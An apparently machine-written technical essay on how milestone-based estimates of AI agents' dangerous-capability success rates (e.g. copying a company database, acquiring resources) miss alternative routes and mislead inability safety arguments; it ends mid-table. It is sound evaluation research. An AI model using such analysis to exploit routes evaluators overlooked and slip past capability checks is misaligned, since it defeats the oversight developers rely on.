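# Alternative solution routes and the single-path assumption in milestone-based success estimates

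## How milestone estimates work and what they assume

A milestone estimate is a calculation of how often an AI agent would complete a long task. Evaluators use it when the agent succeeds too rarely for them to count successes. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, write code or browse the web over many turns. The evaluator splits the task into ordered intermediate results, called milestones, measures how often the agent gets from each one to the next, and multiplies the rates. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in 2024 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, where they applied it to tasks that a developer would rather its model could not do, such as setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources.

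A *route* is a sequence of intermediate results that leads to the goal. Two runs that differ only in wording or small details follow the same route. The product includes successes by only one route, so it can be lower than the *end-to-end success rate*, which is what the evaluator wants to know. That rate is the probability that an agent starting from the beginning reaches the goal by any route.

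### Counting full runs

The direct way to estimate the end-to-end success rate is to run the agent from the start many times and divide the number of successes by the number of runs. This estimate is right on average, whatever routes the agent takes, so the only real objection is the number of runs it requires. If an agent has a 1 in 400 chance of success on each run, the evaluator will need 400 runs on average to see one success. A batch of 100 runs will show no successes about 78% of the time, and the evaluator needs about 1,200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

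Nobody makes that many runs of a long task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests agents on simulated company networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 2026 results for a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Ten attempts are enough to show that rates like these are substantial, but they provide little information about a model that fails every time, because an agent with a true success rate of one in four would still fail all ten attempts in about one batch out of eighteen.

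Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that with a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. But a record with no events is less informative the rarer the event is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a test of 520 prompts that draws no harmful answer. That result is 0.77 times as probable if the model does harm once in 1,000 prompts as it is if the rate is once in 2,000. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence, so the test barely distinguishes the two rates.

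### Measuring stage by stage

The milestone method replaces the count of full runs with a set of shorter measurements. A *milestone* is an intermediate result that the evaluator expects a successful run to reach. Evaluators usually take the milestones from a *reference solution*, which is the solution an expert wrote for the task. For each milestone they put the agent in a prepared state, as if it had just completed everything before, and record how often it reaches the next one. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, who studied the method as a statistical estimator, write the calculation as follows, with M₁ to Mₙ for the completed milestones:

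P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that". The result is called the *chained estimate*. Phuong and colleagues took the prepared states from a human-written "golden" solution, so an agent starting at the third milestone had an expert's work on the first two already in place. Højmark and colleagues instead drew them at random from the agent's own successful runs of the previous stage.

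Multiplying the stage pass rates gives an estimate of zero when the agent never passes a given stage, but a few failures do not make success impossible. Phuong and colleagues had this problem with a task called "Implement paper", which has four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models in the published record, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, failed all ten unaided runs at each milestone.

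Phuong and colleagues handled the zeros with a Bayesian method. Before any run, they treated every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally credible (a uniform prior), separately for each stage. After ten failures, the credibility of a rate p is proportional to (1 − p)¹⁰, which favours low rates and gives an average rate of 1/12. Four such averages multiply to 1 in 20,736. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit for the product rather than this average. The product lies below that limit with 97.5% credibility, and for "Implement paper" the limit was below 1 in 2,700.

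Ten failures at a single stage, with the same prior, only put that stage's success rate below about 28%. An evaluator who started from a uniform prior on the whole task and made only full runs would need nearly 10,000 failures in a row to reach a limit of 1 in 2,700. Forty short runs can reach the same limit only because the evaluator also assumes that a successful agent must get through all four stages.

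The priors also affect the estimate. With a uniform prior on each stage's pass rate, the product averages 1 in 16 for four stages and 1 in 1,024 for ten, before the agent has attempted anything. An evaluator who divides the same task into more stages therefore starts from a lower estimate. Smaller stages should also be easier to pass, which would raise the estimate once there are data, but with ten runs per stage this effect may be weak.

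### How much the stages save

A small example shows how large the method's statistical advantage is. Suppose a task has two milestones, the agent passes each with probability 1/20, and there is no other route to the goal. The end-to-end success rate is then 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400.

If an evaluator makes 100 full runs, about 95 will end at the first stage and provide no information about the second. Making 100 trials of each stage instead takes roughly the same amount of computing, since each trial covers only part of the task. About five trials then succeed at each stage, and the chance that the estimate comes out as zero falls from 78% to about 1%. The variance, which measures how widely an estimate scatters around its average, is a little over 9.5 times lower than with full runs. Full runs give an estimate of 0.25% with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points, while the two-stage estimate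 has a typical error of 0.16 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues prove that splitting a task never increases the variance, provided that the product of the stage rates really is the success rate. For stage rates p₁ to pₙ with product p, their proof comes down to the inequality

(1/p₁ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1) ≤ 1/p − 1

in which the left side stands for the scatter of the chained estimate and the right side for that of the full runs. In the example the left side is 38 and the right side 399. (The ratio of the two is 10.5 rather than 9.6 because the formula omits a small cross term.) If the evaluator keeps the overall rate at 1/400 and divides the task into four equally hard stages, the left side falls to about 14, and with eight stages to about 9. Most of the saving comes from the first cut.

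The idea is much older than language models. Højmark and colleagues relate it to subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate the probability that a structure fails, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace the same idea, called multilevel splitting, to work from 1951. In the classical setting, as Yang and colleagues describe it, the rare event is usually a score above some threshold, and lower thresholds serve as the intermediate levels. For example, a river that rises to five metres must first pass three and four metres, so no flood can skip a level. An agent's milestones come from a person's view of how to do the task, so success doesn't guarantee that the agent passed them.

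### The single-path assumption

The multiplication requires every success to pass all the listed milestones in the listed order, which is the *single-path assumption*. The chained estimate approximates the probability that a run reaches the goal through the whole list, in order. Every such run is a success, so this probability can never exceed the end-to-end success rate. The two are equal only if successes by any other route have probability zero. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, who derived limits with a stricter guarantee from the "Implement paper" record, made it an explicit condition of their model that the agent skips no milestone and has no alternative route.

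A second condition is that the prepared states must resemble those the agent would have reached by itself. An expert's code may make the next stage easier than the agent's own code would because it is tidy, or harder because its layout is unfamiliar. Such a mismatch can raise or lower the estimate, whereas a missing route can only lower it.

The single-path assumption is more plausible for some tasks than for others. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to set up a Bitcoin wallet, and the milestones are to download wallet software, create a wallet and generate an address. Each step uses what the previous one produced, so it is hard to imagine another order. But an agent that programs well could compute an address with a few lines of cryptographic code and never download a wallet, so the assumption is a judgement about what agents are likely to do. The order is less fixed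 in "Build product", from the same set. The agent is meant to sign up for a recipe service called Spoonacular and then install Flask, a web framework, but it could install Flask first.

The single-path assumption fails in bug fixing. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a large codebase in which several repairs could sensibly come first. Suppose an agent always fixes three independent bugs, A, B and C, in random order. Its end-to-end success rate is 100%. An evaluator who sets the milestones as A, B, C, and fails any run that fixes something else first, finds that the agent starts with A one time in three, then goes on to B half of the time, and then always finishes with C. The chained estimate is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1, or one in six. The evaluator could correct this estimate by allowing any order and checking only that all three bugs are fixed, but that requires running the whole task end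 to end.

Evaluators often have only one reference solution to work from. *DynSTEER* (2026), which proposes evaluating agents stage by stage, describes existing evaluators of agents' intermediate steps as relying mostly on a single reference path, although open-ended tasks often have several valid solutions. Højmark and colleagues compared chained estimates with measured success rates and found that the estimates were mostly too low.

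### Why the direction of the error matters

A low estimate is harmless for many purposes. It is the cautious choice for a company advertising its agent, or for a researcher who wants to show that agents have reached a certain skill. But when a test is meant to show that agents lack a dangerous capability, the cautious choice is to estimate too high.

Developers use such tests to support an *inability argument*, that a model is safe because it cannot do a specified dangerous thing. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, put the claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", and observed that developers at the time relied largely on such arguments, whether or not they spelled them out. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says the argument is implicit whenever someone uses a capability evaluation to show that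 a system is safe. It adds that confidence in the argument should fall as a model's results approach the level considered dangerous.

An inability argument needs an upper limit on the success rate. If the limit is too high, the developer loses time on further tests or on safeguards that the model did not need. If it is too low, a model that can do the dangerous task is wrongly judged incapable. *Safety Cases* (2024), which set out the standard form of the argument, requires the red team, the people who look for ways to cause harm, to be about as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI systems themselves. A milestone list from one reference solution meets that requirement only if the expert who wrote it has thought of every route the agent might try.

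Suppose a developer will release a model only if it completes a dangerous task less than once in 1,000 attempts. An upper limit of 1 in 2,700, like the one for "Implement paper", satisfies this rule. But if the agent also has an unlisted route that works once in 200 attempts, its true success rate is more than five times what the rule permits. The limit's 97.5% credibility doesn't account for that route, because it reflects only the uncertainty from the small number of runs at the listed stages. Observing a thousand failures at each stage instead of ten would make the limit far lower without changing how often the unlisted route works.

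## The probability of success when there are several routes

A short equation gives the gap between what a chained estimate measures and the end-to-end success rate. Let S be the event that a run reaches the goal, and let C be the event that it reaches the goal after passing all the listed milestones in the listed order. The successes divide into those that follow the list and those that don't:

P(S) = P(C) + P(S without C)

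A chained estimate with no measurement error equals P(C), so it is less than P(S) by the last term. That term can be zero even when other routes exist, if this agent never reaches the goal by one of them.

The ratio P(C)/P(S) is the share of successes that follow the list. If one success in three follows the list, the true success rate is three times P(C), and if one in fifty does, the true rate is fifty times P(C). Evaluators can't estimate this share from the stage trials, because each trial only records whether the agent reached the next listed milestone. They would need a collection of complete successes, but they use milestones when they have almost none.

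### A task with a shortcut

Suppose an agent has to copy a customer database from a company's file server. The expert's solution has four milestones: access to an employee's computer, an administrator's password, control of the file server, and the copied database. The agent passes each stage with probability 0.1, so the chained estimate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

The expert overlooked a shortcut. The agent can take control of the server directly from the employee's computer through an unpatched software flaw, which succeeds with probability 0.02. The expert's route from the computer to the server uses the password and has two stages, so it succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

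The effect on P(S) depends on what the agent does once it is on the employee's computer. A persistent agent tries the expert's way and, if that fails, tries the shortcut. If the first failure doesn't affect the second attempt, the agent gets control of the server with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298. Its end-to-end success rate is 0.1 × 0.0298 × 0.1, or about 3 in 10,000. P(C) accounts for 1 in 10,000, and the shortcut accounts for the rest.

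Another agent might pick one of the two ways with equal probability and stay with it until the run ends. It gets control of the server with probability 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.015, so P(S) is 1.5 in 10,000. Real agents probably fall between this agent and the persistent one. A larger budget of time or tokens should move an agent towards the persistent one, since it has more room to try the other way after a failure.

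Both calculations assume that the last stage is equally hard whichever route the agent took, which may be wrong. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes comparing full runs with a prediction built from short stages, warns that a valid alternative solution at one stage may not fit a later starting state taken from the reference solution. In the example, an agent that came through the software flaw has no administrator's password. If the database requires one, the agent might complete the last stage only one time in 100 after the shortcut, and the persistent agent's success rate would be about 1.2 in 10,000. But if the flaw gives the agent more control than the expert had, and the agent then completes the last stage half of the time, the rate would be about 11 in 10,000. The evaluator's figure of 0.1 for that stage applies to neither case, because it comes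 from trials that started with the expert's work.

### Routes as paths through a network

Reliability engineers worked out much of the mathematics of alternative routes in the 1960s, for machines and communication networks with spare parts. In their University of Oslo textbook *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, Huseby and Dahl describe a system as a set of components that each either work or fail. A *path set* is a set of components that, if they all work, are enough to make the system work. It is minimal if removing any component leaves a set that is no longer enough. The system works exactly when all the components of at least one minimal path set work.

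For an agent's task, the components are the stages, and a stage works on a given run if the agent would pass it if it got there. The minimal path sets are the routes. The database task has two routes. One consists of the expert's four stages, and the other consists of the first stage, the software flaw and the last stage. A chained estimate treats the task as a series system, which has a single path set and fails if any component fails.

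Write Rⱼ for the event that every stage of route j works. If the list of routes is complete, then

largest P(Rⱼ) ≤ P(S) ≤ P(R₁) + P(R₂) + … + P(Rₙ)

The lower bound holds because the agent succeeds at least as often as its best route works. The upper bound holds because every success uses at least one route, and adding the routes' probabilities counts a success more than once if several routes work. Neither bound requires the stages or the routes to be independent. For the persistent agent, the expert's route works 1 time in 10,000 and the shortcut route works 2 times in 10,000, so P(S) lies between 2 and 3 in 10,000. Huseby and Dahl note that the sum is a very good approximation when the components have probabilities near 0, and an extremely poor one when they are near 1, where the sum can exceed 1. The approximation is therefore good for dangerous tasks that agents rarely complete. If a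 route is left out, the upper bound is no longer valid, but the lower bound still holds.

The exact value for two routes comes from the inclusion–exclusion formula, which subtracts the runs that the sum counted twice:

P(R₁ or R₂) = P(R₁) + P(R₂) − P(R₁ and R₂)

Both routes work if the shared first and last stages, the two password stages and the software flaw all work. If the stages are independent, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.02 in 10,000. Subtracting it from 3 in 10,000 gives 2.98 in 10,000, the figure found above. The product includes each shared stage only once, whereas multiplying the two route probabilities together would count the shared stages twice.

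That mistake barely changes the answer when probabilities are low, but it is serious when they are high. Suppose the agent passes a shared first stage half of the time and can then finish in either of two ways, each with a 0.9 probability of working. The correct success rate is 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5%. Treating the two routes as independent gives 70%, even though only half of the runs pass the first stage. Huseby and Dahl describe a similar error by a Norwegian ship certification agency assessing a fishing boat. The same engine drove the propeller and could supply the electricity, but the agency combined the two failure probabilities as if they were independent. It calculated a 73% chance that the system would fail within a year, when the correct figure was 63%.

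Esary and Proschan published tighter general bounds in 1963. As Koutras, Papastavridis and Petakos (1996), in *Bounds for coherent reliability structures*, summarise them, the upper bound uses the minimal path sets and the lower bound uses the minimal cuts, which are sets of components such that every route needs at least one of them. With independent components, the upper bound is the probability that at least one route would work if the routes shared no parts:

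P(S) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(R₁)) × (1 − P(R₂)) × … × (1 − P(Rₙ))

For the persistent agent this gives 2.9998 in 10,000, hardly better than the plain sum. The lower bound from the cuts is 1.4 in 10,000, which is worse than the 2 in 10,000 from the shortcut route alone. In an example with four components, Huseby and Dahl also found that the best single path gave the better lower bound at low probabilities, while the cuts did better at high probabilities. An evaluator who knows the routes to a rarely completed task therefore loses little by using the simple bounds.

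A signal spreads through every open connection in a network at once, whereas an agent has to choose where to go. For an agent that picks a single route, P(Rⱼ) has to be the probability that the agent takes route j and that it works. If the agent is equally likely to take either route, these probabilities are 0.5 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000, and P(S) is their sum, 1.5 in 10,000, because no run can follow both routes. Using the rates at which each route works *when tried* would give a lower bound of 2 in 10,000, which is higher than the true probability.

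The choice also breaks the assumption, part of Huseby and Dahl's definition of a system, that repairing a component never makes the whole worse. If the software flaw looked promising but led nowhere, the agent that picks at even odds would waste half of its runs on it, and its success rate would fall to 0.5 in 10,000, half of what it would be without that option.

### How small routes add up

Many rare routes can together add substantially to an agent's success rate. If the expert's route and a hundred others each work once in 10,000 runs, and no two work on the same run, the hundred others add 1 percentage point to the success rate. The expert's route would then account for about one success in a hundred. In 1,000 full runs, the evaluator would see about ten successes, most by different routes, and any particular route would have less than a 10% chance of appearing. To keep the total from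 a hundred unlisted routes below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator who relies on the sum would have to show that each works less than once in 100,000 runs on average.

A task can plausibly have a hundred routes, since routes multiply when stages have alternatives. Suppose two experts each write a four-stage solution to the database task, and the agent passes every stage of either solution with probability 0.1. If the solutions have nothing in common, a persistent agent that tries both succeeds about 2 times in 10,000. But if their intermediate results are interchangeable, the agent can use either expert's method at each stage, which makes 2⁴ = 16 routes. It then passes each stage with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 and succeeds with probability 0.19⁴, or about 13 times in 10,000, although each route alone still works only once in 10,000 runs. With ten stages there would be 1,024 routes, and the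 success rate would be about 600 times that of any single route.

Huseby and Dahl state as a general property of systems that a spare for every component is better than a complete spare system. Even partial mixing of paths creates routes that nobody wrote down. In their bridge example, one connection joins two separate two-part paths at their midpoints, which gives four minimal path sets instead of two. An evaluator who collects several reference solutions and adds up their chained estimates will therefore miss the routes that combine parts of different solutions.

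The success rate rises from 1 to 13 in 10,000 only if the agent tries the other method after a failure. An agent that picks one method at random at each stage still succeeds 1 time in 10,000, because all the routes are equally good. The chained estimate for this agent can still be far too low. If the evaluator lets it work freely but counts only one expert's milestones, it appears to pass each stage with probability 0.05, and the estimate is 1 in 160,000, because only one success in 16 follows that expert's route at every stage.

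Exact calculation becomes difficult as the number of routes grows. The inclusion–exclusion formula for n routes begins with 2ⁿ − 1 terms, or 65,535 for 16 routes, although many can cancel or merge. Calculating the probability that a signal gets from one given point of a network to another was among the first problems that Leslie Valiant classed as #P-complete in 1979. An efficient exact method is unlikely to exist for counting problems in this category. According to Feng, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Approximating two-terminal network reliability*, the problem remains #P-complete if every connection works with probability 1/2, and also if the network has no loops.

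Feng and colleagues found an efficient method for approximating this probability in every network, to any relative accuracy the user chooses. Its running time grows roughly with the number of points times the number of connections. Like milestone trials, the method saves the state of a search when the search reaches a point and restarts many later searches from the saved states, so it doesn't have to repeat the whole journey to reach a rare destination. It stays unbiased with many routes because it saves states at many points, not just along one line, and sorts the routes by the last of those points that each one passes, so every route counts exactly once.

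However, the user must know the whole network and the probability of each connection, and the connections must be independent. An evaluator's map of a task might have only twenty or thirty intermediate results, few enough for a computer to handle easily, so the hard part is knowing which connections exist.

### Ways of leaving the list

Successes outside C come about in several ways, and the size of the error differs between them.

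*Reordered milestones* cause an error that an evaluator can often calculate. If n milestones can come in any order and the agent orders them at random, one success in n! (n factorial, the number of possible orders) follows the list. That is one in 24 for four milestones and one in 120 for five. The error can be larger if the agent has fixed habits. For example, if it always begins with the milestone that the expert put third, no success follows the list and the chained estimate is zero. Højmark and colleagues mention crosswords as a task that can be completed in any order. Evaluators can largely avoid this error by telling the agent which milestone to work on. In the bug-fixing example of the previous section, an agent told to fix A, then B, then C would pass every stage, and the chained estimate would be 100%, which is correct. The instruction does no harm here because every order works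 equally well.

A *skipped milestone* can't be corrected that way. Telling the agent to find the administrator's password measures how hard the password is to find, even if the agent could manage without it. If a milestone is entirely unnecessary, its pass rate should not be in the product, and including a pass rate of 0.1 makes the estimate ten times too low.

Milestones that merely help are more common, and they can matter nearly as much. Suppose the agent finds the password one time in ten and then takes over the server one time in ten. Without the password it still takes over the server one time in 100. Its overall chance is

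0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019

The chained estimate includes only the first term, 0.01, so it misses almost half of the total probability of success. The agent is a tenth as likely to succeed without the password, but it lacks the password nine times as often as it has it. The harder a milestone is to reach, the more runs continue without it, so evaluators should look hardest for ways around the stages with the lowest pass rates.

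*Lucky guesses* put a floor under the success rate that has nothing to do with the stages. In one of the tasks that Højmark and colleagues used, the agent must deduce who failed to give a present at a Secret Santa exchange. If there are twelve guests, an agent that has made no progress can name one at random and be right one time in twelve. Writing g for the chance of guessing correctly after the listed route has failed, the success rate is

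P(S) = P(C) + (1 − P(C)) × g

If P(C) is 1 in 10,000, even a guess that works once in 1,000 tries makes the true success rate eleven times the estimate. In a quiz, such a guess is a nuisance that the task designer can remove by asking for an answer that is hard to guess. But when an agent is guessing a password, guessing is a real route to success, because a correct guess still gives the agent access to the server.

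A *wholly different strategy* shares no stages with the expert's route. Instead of breaking into the file server, the agent might find a forgotten copy of the database in public cloud storage, or write to an employee and ask for it. The stage trials give no upper bound on how often this works. A shortcut between two known milestones must still pass the remaining stages, so in the database task, any route through the first and last stages has a success rate of at most 0.1. If a wholly different strategy works once in 100 runs, the true success rate is at least 100 times the chained estimate.

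### When the estimate is too high

All of these errors make the estimate too low, because P(C) can't exceed P(S). But the stage trials may not measure P(C) correctly. Let E be the product of the stage rates that the evaluator measured. Then

E / P(S) = E / P(C) × P(C) / P(S)

The ratio P(C)/P(S) is the share of successes that follow the listed route, so it is never more than 1. The ratio E/P(C) is the factor by which the trials overstate or understate the agent's success on that route, and it can take any positive value. The estimate E is too high exactly when the trials overstate success on the listed route by a larger factor than P(S)/P(C), the factor by which leaving out the other routes lowers the estimate.

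*Steering*, in which an evaluator tells or shows an agent which milestone to pursue next, is a common reason that trials overstate the probability of success by the expert's route. The stage rates then measure how well the agent follows that route given that it takes it, and leave out the chance that it would have taken another. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that revealing a stage's goal changes what the agent knows, so an evaluator shouldn't treat it as simply placing the agent at a new starting point.

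Suppose the agent commits itself to one approach per run. It takes the expert's route with probability r, and that route succeeds with probability q. Otherwise it does something else, which succeeds with probability a. The steered estimate is q, and the truth is

P(S) = r × q + (1 − r) × a

The error is therefore

q − P(S) = (1 − r) × (q − a)

The estimate is too low if the agent's own ideas work better than the expert's route, and too high if they work worse. How often the agent departs from that route affects only the size of the error. This is also why steering does no harm with the interchangeable bugs, where a equals q.

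Suppose an agent in the database task, once on the employee's computer, pursues the password only one time in ten and otherwise follows a dead end until its budget runs out. Its true success rate is 1 in 100,000. Steered trials still give an estimate of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The table compares this agent with the earlier ones, in successes per 10,000 runs. "Free trials" are stage trials in which the agent chooses its own route and the evaluator counts only the listed milestones.

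| What the agent does after the first milestone | True success rate | Estimate from free trials | Estimate from steered trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the expert's route | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tries the expert's route, then the shortcut | 2.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Picks one of the two at even odds | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Takes the expert's route one time in ten, otherwise a dead end | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The steered estimate is the same for all four agents, although their true success rates differ by a factor of 30. Free trials never overestimate the success rate here, because they measure P(C). For the agent that picks at even odds, steering doubles the estimate, which happens to bring it closer to the true rate.

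Steering can greatly inflate the estimate even if it has only a modest effect at each stage. If an unsteered agent would have chosen the expert's next step 56% of the time at each of four stages, and would otherwise have failed, the steered estimate is again ten times too high. An evaluator can also steer without giving any instruction. An agent that starts from an expert's half-finished work can see from the files which approach the expert took, and will probably continue with it.

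An evaluator who makes an inability argument can't count on steering to provide a safety margin. It provides one only if the agent's other approaches are worse than the expert's, and learning that requires evidence about those approaches. Comparing the estimates with full runs won't necessarily reveal the effect of steering either. Højmark and colleagues gave the agent the same prompt in the full runs and the stage trials, including the instruction to submit its results at certain points. The steering was therefore the same in both and would have cancelled out of the comparison. Their finding that the estimates were mostly too low doesn't show how an agent without such instructions would have done.

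Prepared states can inflate the stage rates too. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents repair a series of bugs in the same codebase. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. If the rates at three successive stages were inflated by the same ratio, a chained estimate would be about four times too high, assuming no other errors.

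Hidden conditions that several stages share have the opposite effect, even when there is only one route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues construct a case with two milestones in which one hidden variable determines whether every attempt in a run succeeds. If the variable is favourable with probability r, a trial of either milestone from a fresh start succeeds with probability r, and the product of the two rates is r². But a run that passes one milestone is certain to pass the other, so the true rate is r. Something similar could happen in the database task if a tenth of companies used one weak password everywhere and the agent could get into only those. If each of the four stages were tested on a new company, each pass rate would be 0.1 and the estimate would be 1 in 10,000. The agent would in fact succeed against one company in ten, a thousand times as often. Continuing on the same company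 after each success would avoid the error, because the pass rate at every stage after the first would be 100%.

A general theorem underlies this example. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, call random variables *associated* if any two non-decreasing functions of them have a covariance of zero or more. Roughly, this means that when some of the variables are high, the others don't tend to be low. They prove that for associated events, the probability that all of them happen is at least the product of their separate probabilities. Huseby and Dahl conclude that wrongly assuming independence leads engineers to underestimate the reliability of systems whose parts must all work, and to overestimate the reliability of systems that need only one working part. For systems that combine the two, the direction of the error is uncertain.

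An agent's task with several routes is such a mixture, but at low success rates, dependence between the stages of a route matters much more than dependence between routes. In the database task, dependence between the stages of a single route could raise the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Dependence between the two routes only changes whether the persistent agent succeeds 2 or 3 times in 10,000. It succeeds 2 times if the shortcut works on every run where the expert's route does, and 3 times if the two never work on the same run.

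Stages can also compete for resources, and then the theorem doesn't apply. An agent with a fixed budget has less left for later stages if it spent a lot on earlier ones, so the product of the stage success rates will be too high if every stage trial starts with a full budget. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by saving each successful state with the number of messages the agent had left from the task's total of 30. The next trial from that state started with only those remaining messages.

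## What a record of failures proves when a route is missing

The examples so far assumed the agent's success rates were known. An evaluator sees only the outcomes of a limited number of runs, which may all be failures on a dangerous task. Failures at the listed stages still put an upper limit on P(C), the probability of success by the listed route, and more failures bring that limit closer to P(C). They don't limit P(S), the probability of success by any route. To limit P(S), the evaluator needs either failures of full runs or other evidence about the routes the list leaves out.

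### Limits from full runs

Suppose an agent fails all of N independent full runs. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this record is (1 − p)^N. The evaluator rules out every rate at which the record would have had less than a 2.5% chance. The highest remaining rate is the 97.5% *confidence limit*:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/N)

For large N, the upper limit on the success rate is close to 3.7/N. An agent with a true success rate above that limit would fail all N attempts less than 2.5% of the time.

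A few failed runs put only a weak limit on the success rate. Eight failures in eight runs are still consistent with a rate as high as 37%. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on a small coding agent that failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. When two modified versions of the agent made another 664 runs on those 83 tasks, they solved seven of the tasks at least once. The paper does not attribute these successes to the modifications, because a task that an agent solves one time in ten stays unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time.

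The success rate can be substantial even after hundreds of straight failures. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent* (2026), a program chose the order of steps at random in simulated tool-use workflows, and for one group of workflows the exact chance of success was 1 in 70. All 256 attempts at that group failed. The upper confidence limit from 256 failures is 1.431%, barely above the true rate of 1.429%. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, gave an interval of zero width, because resampling only failures never produces a success. Medical statisticians have long warned against treating zero events as zero risk, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

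A limit from full runs covers every route, including those nobody has thought of, because a run fails only if the agent doesn't reach the goal by any route. Engineers use such limits for safety equipment. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes the testing of the computer system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support the claim, at 99% confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies. About 4,600 tests without a failure are enough to support that claim.

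The tests must resemble real use and be independent. In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), 100,000 tests without a failure give a 99% upper limit on the probability of failure of 3.7 in 100,000 if the tests are independent, but the limit should be higher if there is good evidence that their results are positively correlated. Forty runs of an agent against one simulated company network are not independent, because anything unusual about that network affects all forty.

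### Limits for the listed route

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues start from a record of failures at every milestone, which they call a clean sheet. Because a deployed agent may try a task many times, they calculate a limit on the probability that a series of attempts ever completes it. Each attempt is one try at one milestone.

The limit depends on what a failure costs the agent. Under *full reset*, every failure sends it back to the beginning, and it has to pass all the milestones in an unbroken sequence. With four milestones, such a sequence can start at B − 3 different places in a series of B attempts. The probability of completing the task is therefore at most

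(B − 3) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where p₁ to p₄ are the success rates at the milestones. Under *full retention*, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, so any four successes among the B attempts are enough.

Both limits require three conditions:

- The agent can only pass the next milestone or fall back according to the stated rule. It skips no milestone and has no other route to the goal.
- Every attempt uses one unit of the agent's budget.
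- The chance of passing the next milestone never exceeds a fixed cap, whatever has happened before. This includes anything the agent remembers and any help it has had from a user.

The third condition lets the agent change its approach between attempts, as long as its chances stay under the cap. It excludes an agent that learns enough from its failures to exceed the cap, as well as hidden causes that make several stages easy at once.

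To apply the limits to a deployed agent, the evaluator also has to assume that the agent's success rates in deployment will be no higher than those measured from prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the *transport assumption* and stress that the stage trials don't test it.

### The forty failures, recalculated

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their method to the record for "Implement paper", which has ten failures at each of four milestones. They considered every combination of four success rates that would give forty failures at least a 2.5% chance. Among these combinations, the product of the four rates is largest when each rate is 8.81%. A single rate could be as high as 31%, but only if the other three were zero, which would make the product zero.

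Four factors of 8.81% multiply to 6 in 100,000, or about 1 in 16,600. This is the upper limit on the chance of success in one complete trial, which runs from the beginning of the task until the agent fails or completes it. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is just under 1% in 166 trials and just over 1% in 167. The forty failures are therefore enough to certify 166 complete trials at a risk target of 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

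The formula for full reset certifies 169 single attempts. A computer-assisted proof raises this to 185 by counting the attempts that the agent wastes on sequences that fail partway. Under full retention, the same record certifies only ten attempts. If all four rates were 8.81%, an agent that kept its progress would complete the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. An evaluator who applied the full-reset limit to an agent that can save its work would therefore be badly wrong, even if the task had only one route.

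The limit of 1 in 16,600 for one trial is lower than the 1 in 2,700 that Phuong and colleagues derived from the same failures, but the two are different kinds of limit, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues don't compare them. The earlier figure depends on the uniform priors. The newer one comes from a rule that, as long as the conditions hold, wrongly certifies an agent less than 2.5% of the time, whatever the agent's true rates are.

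This result depends heavily on the transport assumption. If the agent is twice as likely to pass each stage when it continues from its own work as when it starts from an expert's prepared state, its success rate on the listed route could be 16 times the limit, and its chance of completing the task in 166 trials could be 15%. An evaluator can partly check for this by starting some trials from states the agent reached itself, but this isn't possible if the agent never passes a milestone.

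### What a missing route does to the limit

Suppose the agent has an unlisted route that works once in 10,000 trials. Over 166 trials, the chance that it works at least once is

1 − 0.9999¹⁶⁶ ≈ 1.6%

The agent's chance of success is above the 1% target even if it never succeeds by the listed route. The calculation by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues contains no error in this case, but one of its conditions is false. The forty stage trials can't show that the condition is false, because none of them continues past the next listed milestone.

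More stage trials can increase the danger if the developer uses the resulting better limit to allow more attempts. The table applies the same calculation to different numbers of failures, always with four milestones, 97.5% confidence and a 1% target.

| Failures at each milestone | Limit for one trial by the listed route | Complete trials certified | Chance that the unlisted route works in that many trials |
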